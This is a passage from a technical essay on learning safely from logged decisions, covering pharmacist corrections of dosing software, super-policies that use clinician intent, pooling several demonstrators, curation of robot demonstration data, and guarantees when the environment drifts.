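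An agent should not always ignore modifications to its actions. In one test problem, an agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. The Q-learning agent drank the whisky, while the Sarsa and evolution strategy agents avoided it. It makes sense for an agent to ignore an override that will be gone at deployment, but not damage that will remain.

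These results are for a learner that observes the actions that took place. Langlois and Everitt point out that if the learner instead observes the actions before modification, the modification becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning takes it into account. The pharmacist's log of doses ordered is an example of this second case, so an analyst who switches to Q-learning still can't learn from that log how the software would do alone.

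Methods for safe policy improvement also differ in whether their estimates include the pharmacist's later corrections. Baseline bootstrapping assumes that the new policy will make all later decisions, so when the log records doses given, its estimates omit the pharmacist. The repaired version of Soft-SPIBB uses the returns that followed each logged action, which include every later correction. This causes no problem if the baseline probabilities also describe the software and the pharmacist together, but if they describe the software alone, the comparison mixes two baselines.

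P_A depends only on the policy and the current state, but real overseers also respond to what happened earlier. *Q-OIL* (2026) examined human takeovers and found that the robot's action was about as good, relative to the best available one, when people intervened as when they didn't. People stepped in after progress had stalled or reversed for a while, so the mistake may come well before the takeover. An analyst who models overrides from the current state and action alone will misjudge both when people intervene and when the mistake happened.

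### When the person adds nothing

Whether a hospital can do without the person depends largely on what the person knows. Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, compare two automated agents that both have a complete model of the environment. One observes only the recorded variables, while the other also observes what the person intends to do and may follow that intention or depart from it. They prove that the second agent's best policy is never worse than the first's, and that the two policies are equally good if the person's decisions depend only on recorded variables.

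Their simulation shows how much the intention can be worth, even when it comes from a bad decision-maker. A physician decides at each visit whether to give a drug, based on the patient's corticosteroid level, mood and wealth. The agent sees only the corticosteroid level, because mood and wealth are private. Averaging their reward probabilities over the hidden variables gives the chance that the patient is healthy after a visit:

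| Corticosteroid level | Physician's choice | Always treat, or never treat | Opposite of the physician's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The two treatments look equally good from the recorded level alone, so the first agent did barely better than choosing at random, with a total reward of 12,162 against 12,147. The physician earned only 4,649 because this physician picks the worse treatment every time. The agent that saw the physician's decision and did the opposite earned 19,650.

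No real doctor is so reliably wrong, but Zhang and Bareinboim designed the example to show that poor performance alone is not a reason to remove someone, because a person's decision can carry information that is missing from the record.

The theorem is about whether good enough software could replace the person, but it is also easy to misuse it to conclude that the present software can. Suppose the pharmacist relies only on kidney results that are in the chart. The best possible policy that reads the chart then doesn't need the pharmacist, but the hospital's software is not that policy and would still harm 200 patients on its own.

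### Super-policies

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a person may use hidden information that never changes the best decision. In *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction*, Wang, Shi and Qi (2026) work out exactly when such information matters for a single choice between treating and not treating. They use the term *super-policy* for a policy that takes the person's choice as an input.

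In their toy example, S is recorded, U is hidden, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The person's action A matches U with probability 1 − ε, and the reward is 8(A − 0.5)(S − 0.2)(U − 0.3). The values below for ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.4 follow from their general formulas.

| ε | The person | Best policy using S alone | Super-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
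| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

At ε = 0.5 the person's choice is a coin toss, so it gives no information about U. At ε = 0.4 the choice gives some information about U, but knowing it does not improve the policy, because the best action for each value of S is the same whichever action the person picks. This holds for every ε from 0.3 to 0.7. In general, the super-policy beats the best ordinary policy only if, among some patients with identical charts, treatment on average helps those the person would treat and harms those the person would not, or the reverse.

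Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024) reach the same kind of rule from medical statistics in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, and call it a *superoptimal regime*. For each type of patient, it amounts to one of three instructions to the doctor: follow the algorithm, do what you intended, or do the opposite. They also prove that without hidden confounding, using the doctor's intention does not improve the rule.

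The difficulty is that a log never shows what would have happened to the patients whom the doctor treated if they had gone untreated. Stensrud and colleagues get around this by combining the log with a randomized trial:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^{a}\mid A=a']=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y^{a}]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=a]\,P(A=a)}{P(A=a')}$$

Consider again the clinician who sees a hidden condition and treats half the patients, and whose patients average 0.81. The treated patients in the log average 0.90, while a trial that treated everyone would average 0.50. The patients whom the clinician leaves untreated would therefore average (0.50 − 0.90 × 0.5)/0.5 = 0.10 if treated. They average 0.72 untreated, so the superoptimal rule leaves them untreated. The same calculation for the other patients supports treating them, so the rule follows the clinician's intended choice for every patient.

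Evidence from real patients is thin. Both groups analyzed 13,011 patients assessed for intensive care at 48 British hospitals. Stensrud and colleagues estimated seven-day survival at 86% under the doctors' decisions, 93% under the best rule using the chart, and 97% when the rule also used the doctor's intention. The 95% interval for the last figure runs from 77% to 100%, so that rule could be worse than the doctors' decisions. Wang and colleagues, who defined the treatment differently, estimated 88.2% for a rule based on the chart and 88.7% for the super-policy, with standard errors of about 0.3 points each.

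In practice, doctors also have to state their intentions before each decision, and they may state them differently once they know that software will use the answer. Stensrud and colleagues note that a doctor who learns that the rule reverses their decisions for a certain type of patient may well start deciding differently. The rule would then reverse decisions that were already right.

### Recording corrections

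The simplest remedy is to log the order and the dose given as separate fields, along with who changed the dose and why. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends a similar practice in robotics, where the record of each step should include who acted, why control changed, and which later outcomes may count as evidence about the earlier decision.

With both doses in the log, the hospital can see the 190 corrections, but not how many of those orders would have caused harm. The software alone would harm between ten patients, if none of the corrected orders were harmful, and 200, if all of them were. The ten uncorrected orders all did harm, which suggests a number near 200, again provided that the pharmacist missed them by chance. Written reasons would help narrow the range, because the hospital could then tell a correction for a tenfold overdose from one for a preferred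 brand.

A falling number of corrections could also mean either that the software has improved or that the pharmacist is tired. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, warn that fewer interventions may save money but can undermine safety if people withhold help the robot needs. The hospital should therefore track harms alongside corrections.

### Inferring actions that nobody recorded

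Old logs often lack these fields. Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, estimate a policy's value when the recorded action may differ from the true one, using what happened next as a clue. Suppose 95% of the patients whose entry reads "usual dose" really received half, and a high drug level the next morning follows 90% of usual doses but only 10% of half doses. After a high level, the probability that the patient received the usual dose rises from 5% to

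$$\frac{0.05\times 0.9}{0.05\times 0.9+0.95\times 0.1}\approx 0.32$$

The method estimates all these probabilities from the log. It starts with a guess, calculates how likely each action is to be the true one in each record, re-estimates the probabilities using those likelihoods as weights, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates converge.

In simulations where 5% to 30% of the recorded actions were wrong, five standard methods gave biased estimates. The new method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 91% to 98% of runs. The simulated errors were random, though, while a pharmacist's corrections concentrate on dangerous orders.

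Two of the assumptions are a problem for overrides in particular. The recorded action must carry some information about the true one, but in the pharmacist's log all 200 entries read "usual dose" whether or not the pharmacist halved it. The software would have to order some half doses itself for the method to apply. Also, once the state and the true action are known, the recorded action must give no further information about the outcome. This fails if the pharmacist halves doses for patients who look frail, because a mismatch between order and dose is then a sign of frailty.

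Bian and colleagues also applied the method to 500 intensive care stays for sepsis, comparing policies by their expected discounted total of organ-failure scores, where lower is better. Under the new method, always giving intravenous fluids scored clearly better than never giving them (62.1 versus 68.6). Under a standard method that assumes the records are accurate, the scores were 66.3 and 67.2, with widely overlapping intervals. Correcting for misrecorded actions can therefore change a conclusion, but nobody knows which treatments these patients received, so we can't tell from these data which analysis is right.

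### Keeping the overseer, or leaving in stages

If the hospital keeps the pharmacist, the comparison with the old arrangement stays meaningful, but the hospital has to pay a salary and the pharmacist may be overloaded. Part-time oversight is a compromise, and Zhang and Bareinboim also simulated agents that could consult the physician only part of the time. Agents limited to 10% of the time achieved about 11% of the possible gain, those limited to 50% achieved 46%, and those limited to 90% achieved 88%. The gain was roughly proportional to the time because the physician's decision was about equally informative for every patient. When dangerous cases are easy to identify, as with failing kidneys, a few well-chosen checks should achieve much more than a proportional share of the gain.

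Even if the hospital removes the pharmacist gradually, a small trial can be both harmful and uninformative. If a random 1% of the 10,000 orders go unchecked, about two dangerous ones will reach patients. There is also a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 unchecked orders is dangerous, which would make the software look safe. The 190 corrections show the danger much more clearly, without harming anyone.

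The hospital should first reduce the need for corrections. It can retrain the software on the doses actually given, keep the pharmacist checking every order, and count the corrections. If the pharmacist still catches 95% of dangerous orders and finds none in 3,000, the rule of three bounds the rate of dangerous orders at 3/(0.95 × 3,000), or about 0.11%. The hospital should drop some checks only after that, starting with orders whose effects doctors can reverse. If the pharmacist keeps making useful corrections however much the software improves, the pharmacist probably knows something that isn't in the chart, in which case more training on the same chart won't remove the need for the pharmacist.

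## Several demonstrators treated as one policy

A hospital log usually combines the decisions of many people. Doctors on the same ward differ in skill, habits and goals, and each changes with practice and fatigue. Methods for safe policy improvement mostly assume that a single policy produced the log. This *pooled policy* takes each action in a state as often as that action appears in the combined records for that state. If 70 of 100 records for a state show a steroid, no matter who ordered it, the pooled policy gives a steroid in that state 70% of the time.

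People can do the same task equally well in different ways. *TRIP-Bag* (2026), which presents a portable system for controlling robot arms by hand, reports where people brought two arms together to split an egg. Each person had a distinct zone, and one person's zone moved when the equipment was at a different height.

### Pooling preserves the average

If the reward and next state depend only on the current recorded state and action, the pooled policy's value is exactly the average of the demonstrators' values, weighted by the number of episodes each contributed. This holds however much the demonstrators differ, and even if some of them act on memory or unrecorded plans.

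The proof uses the *occupancy* of a state-action pair, which is the expected number of times it occurs in an episode, with a visit at step t counting γ to the power t:

$$\mu(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)\Big],\qquad \text{value}=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

The value depends on the occupancies and on nothing else about the policy. Let μ be the average of the demonstrators' occupancies, so that it gives their average value, and let μ(s) be its sum over actions. Define the pooled policy as π̃(a|s) = μ(s,a)/μ(s). Every visit to a state either starts an episode or follows an earlier visit somewhere, so

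$$\mu(s')=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\mu(s)\,\tilde\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

where p₀ is the distribution of starting states and P gives the transition probabilities. The pooled policy's own occupancy satisfies the same equation. If there were two solutions, passing their difference through the right-hand side would shrink its total size by at least a factor of γ while leaving the difference unchanged, so the difference must be zero. The pooled policy therefore has the same occupancies as the demonstrators together, and the same value.

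Suppose two doctors see equal numbers of patients. Doctor A gives a high dose on the first day, which stabilizes 90% of patients, and then continues treatment in the stable ones. Doctor B gives a low dose, which stabilizes 50%, and then stops. The reward is 1 for a stable patient who continues treatment, 0.6 for a stable patient who stops, and 0 for an unstable patient. Without discounting, A's value is 0.9 and B's is 0.3, for an average of 0.6. In the log, 45% of all patients are A's stable ones and 25% are B's, so the pooled policy continues treatment in 45/70 of stable patients. It stabilizes 70% of patients, and its value is 0.45 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.6, consistent with the theorem. Averaging the doctors' probabilities without counting visits would instead continue treatment in half of stable patients, for a value of only 0.56.

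Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved the result for very general problems, including those with infinite state spaces and those without discounting. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits the discounted case to work going back to 1988.

The theorem preserves averages but not individual episodes. Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops. Suppose a doctor gives a drug for exactly five days and stops on the sixth, and the recorded state is the same every day. Without discounting, the pooled policy stops each day with probability 1/6. Like the doctor, it gives five doses on average, but one patient in six gets none and about 16% get ten or more. A hospital that limits doses per patient could not rely on the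 pooled policy to stay within the limit, although the doctor always did.

The result also extends baseline bootstrapping to wards with several doctors. Simão and colleagues had proved their guarantee for a baseline estimated from records, assuming that the records came from a single policy that depends only on the current state. Laroche and colleagues show that the guarantee holds for any mixture of policies, provided the analyst discounts later records when estimating the baseline. Suppose two doctors see a certain state equally often. Doctor A sees it on the first day and always treats it, while doctor B sees it 20 days later and never treats it. Plain counts give a treatment probability of 0.5. With γ = 0.95, each of B's records counts 0.36 as much as one of A's, so the correct probability is 0.74.

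If one person's policy changes during data collection, the theorem applies to the mixture of that person's past policies. A year of a trainee's logs therefore supports a comparison with the trainee's average performance that year, which may be well below their current performance.

### What breaks the equivalence

An unrecorded plan is harmless by itself. The five-day doctor kept count without writing it down, and the pooled policy still had the right value. But the pooled policy can have the wrong value when the record omits something the plan has already done to the patient. Suppose one clinician gives drug X on two consecutive days and another gives drug Y on both. Either course always works, but switching drugs always fails. If the chart on the second day doesn't show the first day's drug, the pooled policy picks X or Y at random each day and switches drugs in half of the patients, so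 its value is 0.5 although both clinicians have a value of 1. Adding the previous day's drug to the state restores the value to 1, and this is easy because the log already contains the drug. The same repair is impossible if the clinician saw the missing fact but nobody recorded it. In experiments with robot hands, *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) makes the related point that a demonstration can be consistent given what the operator saw but appear inconsistent when the policy's inputs lack those cues.

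The way cases reach the demonstrators can also bias the log, even if every clinician bases treatment only on the chart. Suppose a triage nurse sends patients who look frail to a senior doctor, who treats aggressively, and the rest to a junior doctor, who treats mildly. The chart doesn't record frailty, and half the patients are frail.

| Survival | Frail | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive treatment | 70% | 85% |
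| Mild treatment | 30% | 95% |

In the log, 70% of patients survive with aggressive treatment, 95% with mild treatment and 82.5% overall. The pooled policy chooses a treatment at random and achieves 70% survival. A learner that picks the treatment with the higher logged survival rate will treat everyone mildly and achieve 62.5%. The nurse's judgment is a hidden confounder, and assigning patients by rota would have removed it.

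A poor choice of model can ruin an otherwise sound pooled policy. If half the drivers in a log steer 20 degrees left around an obstacle and half steer 20 degrees right, the pooled policy does each half the time and never hits the obstacle. But a model that outputs a single angle and is trained to minimize squared error will output the mean, zero degrees, and drive into the obstacle. A model that outputs several possible actions with probabilities avoids this. *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026) instead trains separate models on different kinds of demonstration and combines them with a router.

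Even a suitable model needs enough demonstrations of each style. With thirty demonstrations from one person, it learns that person's approach to a task fairly well. Five more from someone with a different approach may be too few to teach it the second approach but enough to disrupt what it learned of the first.

### The average is a weak standard

Suppose three clinicians treat 1,000 patients each and have survival rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The pooled baseline is 0.7, so a new policy with a survival rate of 0.72 is a safe improvement, even with no slack. Across all 3,000 patients, 60 more survive, but the two thirds treated by the first two clinicians are worse off than before. Deaths rise by 180 among the first clinician's patients and by 80 among the second's, and fall by 320 among the third's.

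The hospital would do better to use the new policy only for the third clinician's patients, which would raise overall survival to 0.81. If the third clinician was about to retire anyway, the new policy should be compared with the other two, who average 0.85, and the supposed improvement lowers survival by 13 percentage points.

The baseline also depends on how much of the log each clinician contributed. If the third clinician contributed half and the others a quarter each, the baseline would be 0.625, and a policy with a value of 0.65 would pass even though no clinician had become worse. The value also measures only the recorded reward. If that reward is survival, a clinician might score 0.4 because their patients asked for comfort care.

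The hospital could instead require the new policy to match the best demonstrator. It would have to identify that clinician from the records, and the highest average in the records overstates the clinician's true performance. If 20 clinicians all have a true survival rate of 80% and 100 patients each, the highest observed rate will be about 87% by luck alone, and the new policy would have to match a standard that none of them meets. Choosing the clinician on half of the records and measuring the rate on the other half removes this bias but leaves only 50 patients for the measurement.

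Another option is a separate baseline for each clinician. With 3,000 patients in the pool and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin on the average outcome is about 2.2 percentage points. For three separate averages of 1,000 patients each, with the error probability divided among them, the margin is about 4.5 points. Reducing it to 2.2 takes about four times as much data, or about 40 times as much with 20 clinicians. The theorem for baseline bootstrapping also requires data collected under the baseline, so a hospital that copies the best clinician's decisions can count only that clinician's records toward the threshold.

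### When pooled probabilities give valid importance weights

For a single decision, an analyst can divide by the pooled probability of the chosen action and ignore who chose it. The derivation of importance weighting uses only how often each action appears in each state, and one doctor or 20 can produce the same frequency. Between them, the doctors must sometimes take every action the candidate policy might take, and patients must be assigned to them by chance or for reasons recorded in the chart.

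When an episode has several decisions, multiplying the pooled probabilities usually gives the wrong weight. Suppose two demonstrators contribute equally to a log with two decisions per episode. One always goes left and the other always goes right, and the recorded state never changes. Going left earns 0.5 each time, so a candidate that always goes left is worth 1. Half of the episodes are "left, left", but multiplying the pooled probabilities gives this sequence a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The weight is therefore 4 instead of 2, and the estimated value is 2, twice the most any policy can earn. If the same total reward were spread over ten decisions, the estimate would be 512.

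The correct denominator averages over demonstrators after multiplying, instead of before:

$$\sum_i w_i\prod_t \pi_i(a_t\mid s_t)\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \prod_t\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here wᵢ is demonstrator i's share of the episodes and πᵢ is that person's policy. This requires a log that identifies the demonstrators and has enough records to estimate each one's probabilities. If the log doesn't identify them, an analyst can instead weight each step by the ratio of the candidate's occupancy of that state-action pair to the log's. These weights are valid for a pooled log because a policy's value depends only on its occupancies, but the analyst has to estimate how often the candidate would visit each pair.

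### One operator against six

The standard data on this question come from robomimic, a set of robot tasks for comparing methods that learn from human demonstrations. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it. One experienced operator provided 200 demonstrations of each task. Six others provided 50 each, and the investigators classed two of them as better, two as okay and two as worse. The table shows success rates on Square, a simulated task in which a robot arm places a square nut on a rod. Both models imitate the operators, but one uses only the current state, while the other also uses recent states.

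| Demonstrations used for training | Number | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| All six operators | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Two better operators | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Two better and two worse | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Two worse operators | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |

Training on demonstrations from six operators gave worse results than training on one operator's, despite 100 extra demonstrations. But the single operator was experienced, so this comparison can't separate the effect of skill from that of variety. The bottom three rows are more informative. Adding demonstrations from the two worse operators to those from the two better ones lowered success by 12 percentage points for a model without memory and raised it by seven for a model with memory. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people act on what happened earlier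 as well as on what they currently see. Memory may also help a model tell which operator's style it is following. Replacing a model that can represent several possible actions with one that outputs a single action also lowered success on the six-operator data, most of all on a two-armed task, where it fell by 58% in relative terms.

These figures overstate every method's performance, because the investigators tested many saved versions of each model in the simulator and reported the best. Choosing a version without the simulator lowered success by at least a tenth.

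All the demonstrations in these datasets complete the task, so if the state contained all the relevant information, the exact pooled policy would succeed every time, given enough time. The failures in the table don't contradict the occupancy theorem. They come from information missing from the state, from the models and from having too few records. A value calculated for the pooled policy can therefore be far too high for the policy that someone trains.

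### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

A learner that knows who gave each demonstration can try to work out whom to trust. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that every demonstrator follows the same ideal policy π* mixed with random errors:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

The expertise ρᵢ(s) ranges from 0 for someone acting at random to 1 for an expert. It may differ between states because a person can be good at one part of a job and bad at another. The method finds the ideal policy and the expertise levels that together make the log most probable.

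The log may not uniquely determine a doctor's expertise and the ideal policy. If a doctor chooses A 75% of the time and B 25%, the doctor could be a perfect expert whose ideal is to mix them that way, or equally a half expert whose ideal is always to choose A. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the ideal policy is recoverable under conditions that include already knowing which skills each state requires. The model of errors is a bigger concern on a ward. Doctors often share bad habits, which would look like expertise if everyone had them, and a lone doctor who had abandoned such a habit could look erratic.

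On the six-operator Square data, the method only tied with the model with memory, at 78.0%. Its average over seven subsets of the operators was higher, at 66.4% against 61.6%. It also ranked five groups of chess players correctly from their endgame moves, without access to their ratings, although the estimated expertise ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

In one test, three simulated demonstrators each mastered a different one of three grid tasks. When they acted correctly only 10% of the time on the other two tasks, the learned policy scored 0.80 and the best demonstrator 0.58, because the method combined the three specialties. When they acted correctly half the time on those tasks, the learned policy scored 0.86 and the best demonstrator 0.90. When all three were experts on every task, the scores were 0.89 and 0.94. The method can therefore outperform every demonstrator in the log, but it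 can also fall below the best one, and it does not indicate which has happened.

### Asking for compatible demonstrations

In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of adding a new person's data to an existing set. They trained a base policy on one operator's demonstrations, then added the same number or fewer from another operator and retrained it. The table gives success rates on three simulated tasks.

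| Added to the base data | Square nut | Round nut | Hammer in drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.7% | 13.3% | 24.7% |
| Most compatible operator | 54.3% | 26.7% | 38.0% |
| Least compatible operator | 27.3% | 7.3% | 4.0% |
| Least compatible operator, filtered | 37.3% | 13.3% | 4.0% |

On the hammer task, adding five demonstrations to the original 25 cut success from about a quarter to 4%. Using models that can represent several actions or remember earlier states did not reliably prevent such losses. In a model with memory, the same five demonstrations reduced success from 43.3% to 8.7%.

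The filter in the last row scores every new action. If the base policy's prediction for a state is uncertain, any action counts as compatible. If the prediction is certain, the score falls from 1 to 0 as the new action moves away from the predicted one. Gandhi and colleagues also used the score while people were demonstrating. Participants first watched five of the base operator's demonstrations to learn the operator's style, then saw a green or red light as they worked. The system rejected a demonstration if more than 5% of its steps were incompatible.

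They tried this with a real robot arm that slides a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The base policy succeeded 60% of the time. Retraining it on five ordinary demonstrations from a new user lowered the average to 30%, while retraining on five guided ones raised it to 85%. Only four users took part, and all gave their ordinary demonstrations first, so practice may account for some of the gain. The effect was much smaller on the round-nut task, which had 16 participants. The base policy succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 9.6% after ordinary demonstrations and 15.7% after guided ones. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) describes a similar approach in which operators receive written feedback after every episode.

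This approach treats the first operator's behavior as the standard even when it is wrong, so a newcomer who has found a better way to handle a familiar situation gets a red light. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge this problem for tasks in which people have real preferences, such as whether to put the milk or the cereal in the bowl first.

### Curating the data after collection

*Curation* means removing demonstrations from a finished dataset before training. *TUCO* (2026) distinguishes methods that score a demonstration by its own properties from those that score it by its usefulness for target data or for the trained policy.

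Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, use the first approach. They score each demonstration by its contribution to the *mutual information* between states and actions:

$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S)$$

The score is based on entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and is high when actions vary over the whole dataset but are predictable once the state is known. Two people who do the same thing differently make actions harder to predict, so the method tends to drop one style. On a robomimic task with a soda can, training on the filtered data raised success by more than ten percentage points over training on all the data. On a real-world task, putting a pen in a cup, using all the data worked slightly better. The method can also favor demonstrations in which the robot pauses for a long time, since standing still is predictable.

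The other approach uses *influence functions*, which estimate, without retraining, how the trained policy would change if one demonstration counted for slightly more. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) run the trained policy, note which attempts succeed, and trace each action back to the demonstrations that encouraged it. A demonstration gains credit for encouraging actions in successful attempts and loses credit for encouraging actions in failed ones.

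Their recycling-bin experiment shows what can go wrong when a filter favors consistent demonstrations. In two thirds of the demonstrations the bin was slid into place, and in the other third it was lifted. When the investigators then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable, the policy trained on all the data failed every time. Influence-based curation kept more of the lifting demonstrations and raised success to between 84% and 88%. The mutual-information filter rated lifting as low quality because it varied more, and the resulting policy still slid the bin. On a hospital ward, such a filter could discard data from the one doctor whose approach still works when the mix of patients changes.

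How much data to remove also depends on the task. Agia and colleagues found that about 15% of the six-operator data was enough for the easiest robomimic task, while removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on the Square task.

In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) measure influence against a small set of demonstrations that show the desired behavior, so they don't need to run the policy. On a dataset of 100 successes and 100 failures, with ten successes as the reference, their selection led to 99.2% success, compared with 76.0% for the best alternative. However, separating deliberate failures from successes is easier than choosing between competent demonstrators, and what counts as good depends on the reference set.

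*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, June 2026) suggests caution about simple quality scores. Bedi corrupted 40% of the demonstrations in a simulated pick-and-place task. When the corruption was subtle, such as shaky movement, filtering by smoothness gave 70% success, close to the 72% from perfect filtering. When the robot instead dropped the object halfway, smoothness scores ranked the faulty demonstrations above the good ones. Filtering by smoothness then gave 27% success, compared with 36% for no filtering and 63% for perfect filtering. With three runs per method, the drop from 36% to 27% could be chance. A method that compared where the arm went with the most similar demonstrations reached 48%. *Learning from the Best* (2026) reports a 16% higher success rate on a two-armed robomimic task after keeping the smoothest 50 of 300 demonstrations. The two results are compatible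 if the weaker operators in the robomimic task were mostly unsteady and seldom did the wrong thing.

### Filtering and the guarantee

Filtering does not preserve a guarantee relative to the original baseline, because the remaining records come from a different mixture of behavior. Whether another guarantee holds depends on how the filter works. If a hospital keeps only the doctors with ten years' experience, the remaining log is a fair sample of those doctors' work, and every theorem applies with them as the new baseline. The guarantee then does not cover how the new policy compares with the doctors who were left out, which may be acceptable if they were worse.

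Filtering by outcome is more damaging. Suppose doctors choose equally often between a treatment that works 80% of the time and one that works 30% of the time. If an analyst keeps only the successes, both treatments appear to work every time, and baseline bootstrapping can't identify the better one. Imitating the filtered log would still raise the success rate from 55% to 66% in this case, because 73% of the successes come from the better treatment, but this gain can't be measured from the filtered log. Scores such as smoothness or mutual information can cause a milder version of the same problem if they correlate with outcomes.

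A hospital can filter its log and still keep the guarantee if it splits the log first. It can curate the training part freely, train a candidate policy on what remains, and then use the untouched part to run the high-confidence test against the original average. Robot laboratories can run the new policy directly, but they need more attempts than they usually make. The best result in the recycling-bin experiment, 88% success in 25 attempts, has a 95% lower bound of only about 64% by Hoeffding's inequality.

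## When the environment changes after the data are logged

The guarantees compare two policies in M, the environment that produced the log. They bound ρ(π_b, M) − ρ(π, M), but a hospital needs a bound on ρ(π_b, M′) − ρ(π, M′), where M′ is the environment in which the new policy will run. The sixth premise is that M′ is close enough to M for the first bound to imply the second.

Suppose a ward treats an infection with drug A or drug B. Drug A saves 90% of patients who have the ordinary strain and 40% of those who have a resistant one. Drug B saves 80% of patients with the ordinary strain and 70% of those with the resistant one. During logging, 10% of infections were resistant, and doctors gave each drug to half their patients, regardless of strain. The share of infections that are resistant then rises to 50%.

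| Survival | 10% resistant | 50% resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Logged policy (half A, half B) | 82% | 70% |
| New policy (always A) | 85% | 65% |

The baseline got worse, so its past average of 82% no longer describes its performance. The new policy used to be three points ahead of the baseline and is now five points behind.

A baseline policy can get worse while the new policy still outperforms it. If a more dangerous strain lowered survival by ten points with either drug, the old policy would score 72% and the new one 75%. But a high-confidence test with a required level of 82% would have approved the new policy, which no longer reaches that level. Going back to the old policy helps when the comparison has reversed, but here it wouldn't bring survival back to 82%.

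### How far a change can move the comparison

Suppose that for every state and action, the old and new transition probabilities differ by at most ε in total (the L1 distance), and that rewards stay the same. Let V and V′ be the values of one fixed policy in the two environments, and P and P′ the transition probabilities under that policy. Then

$$V-V'=\gamma P\,(V-V')+\gamma\,(P-P')\,V'$$

The last term is the error that each step adds, and it is at most γεV_max. The other term passes on the error from later states, discounted by γ. Adding up the errors from all steps multiplies the limit by 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), so

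$$|\rho(\pi,M)-\rho(\pi,M')|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The values of the two policies could change in opposite directions, so the guaranteed improvement can fall by up to twice this amount. With γ = 0.95, V_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, each policy's value can change by up to 0.19 and the difference between them by up to 0.38, on a scale where values run from −1 to 1. Yet an ε of 0.01 means that only half a percentage point of probability has moved from some next states to others.

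*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) proves the same bound with an extra term for changes in reward and applies it to gradual drift, where the changes add up. If the transition probabilities drift by 0.001 from one patient to the next, the limit on how much each policy's value can change grows by 0.019 per patient and covers the entire range of values after about 105 patients.

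Chandak and colleagues call the bound tight, but their example tests only the reward term because it sets γ to 0, which removes the transition term. The transition term can also come close to its limit. Suppose a policy keeps patients permanently in a state with a value of 1, and a change in the environment adds a 0.5% chance at each step of moving them permanently to a state with a value of −1. With γ = 0.95, the policy's value drops by 0.17, and the limit is 0.19.

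Typical losses are smaller because most changes don't affect every state. Petrik and colleagues prove error bounds that depend on the average error over the states a policy visits. If a change of 0.01 affects only states where a policy spends 2% of its discounted time, the bound on its loss falls from 0.19 to about 0.004.

Changes also tend to move both policies' results in the same direction. In the drug example, survival with A fell by 20 points, so in the worst case the difference between the policies could have changed by 40 points. It changed by only eight because the new policy lost 20 points and the baseline lost 12.

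### Forecasting from the trend

If the change is gradual, the log may already show a trend. Chandak and colleagues use it to make the guarantee about a future episode:

$$\Pr\big(\rho_{k+d}(\pi)\ge\rho_{k+d}(\pi_b)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here k is the latest logged episode and d is how many episodes ahead the new policy will run. The paper's algorithm, SPIN, has five steps.

1. Split the log and use only the training part to choose a candidate.
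2. For each episode in the test part, use importance weighting to estimate what the candidate would have earned at that time.
3. Fit a curve to these estimates and extend it to the future episode. The curve is a weighted sum of fixed functions of time, such as sine waves.
4. Flip the signs of the deviations from the curve at random, refit the curve, and repeat many times. This procedure, called the *wild bootstrap*, shows how uncertain the forecast is.
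5. Forecast the baseline in the same way. Adopt the candidate only if the lower bound of its forecast is above the upper bound of the baseline's.

For example, a candidate's estimated value might fall steadily from 0.90 in January to 0.79 in December while the baseline's stays at 0.82. An ordinary test compares the candidate's average of 0.845 with 0.82 and, given enough data, accepts the candidate. If the trend continues, the candidate's value would be 0.76 by the following March, so SPIN would reject it.

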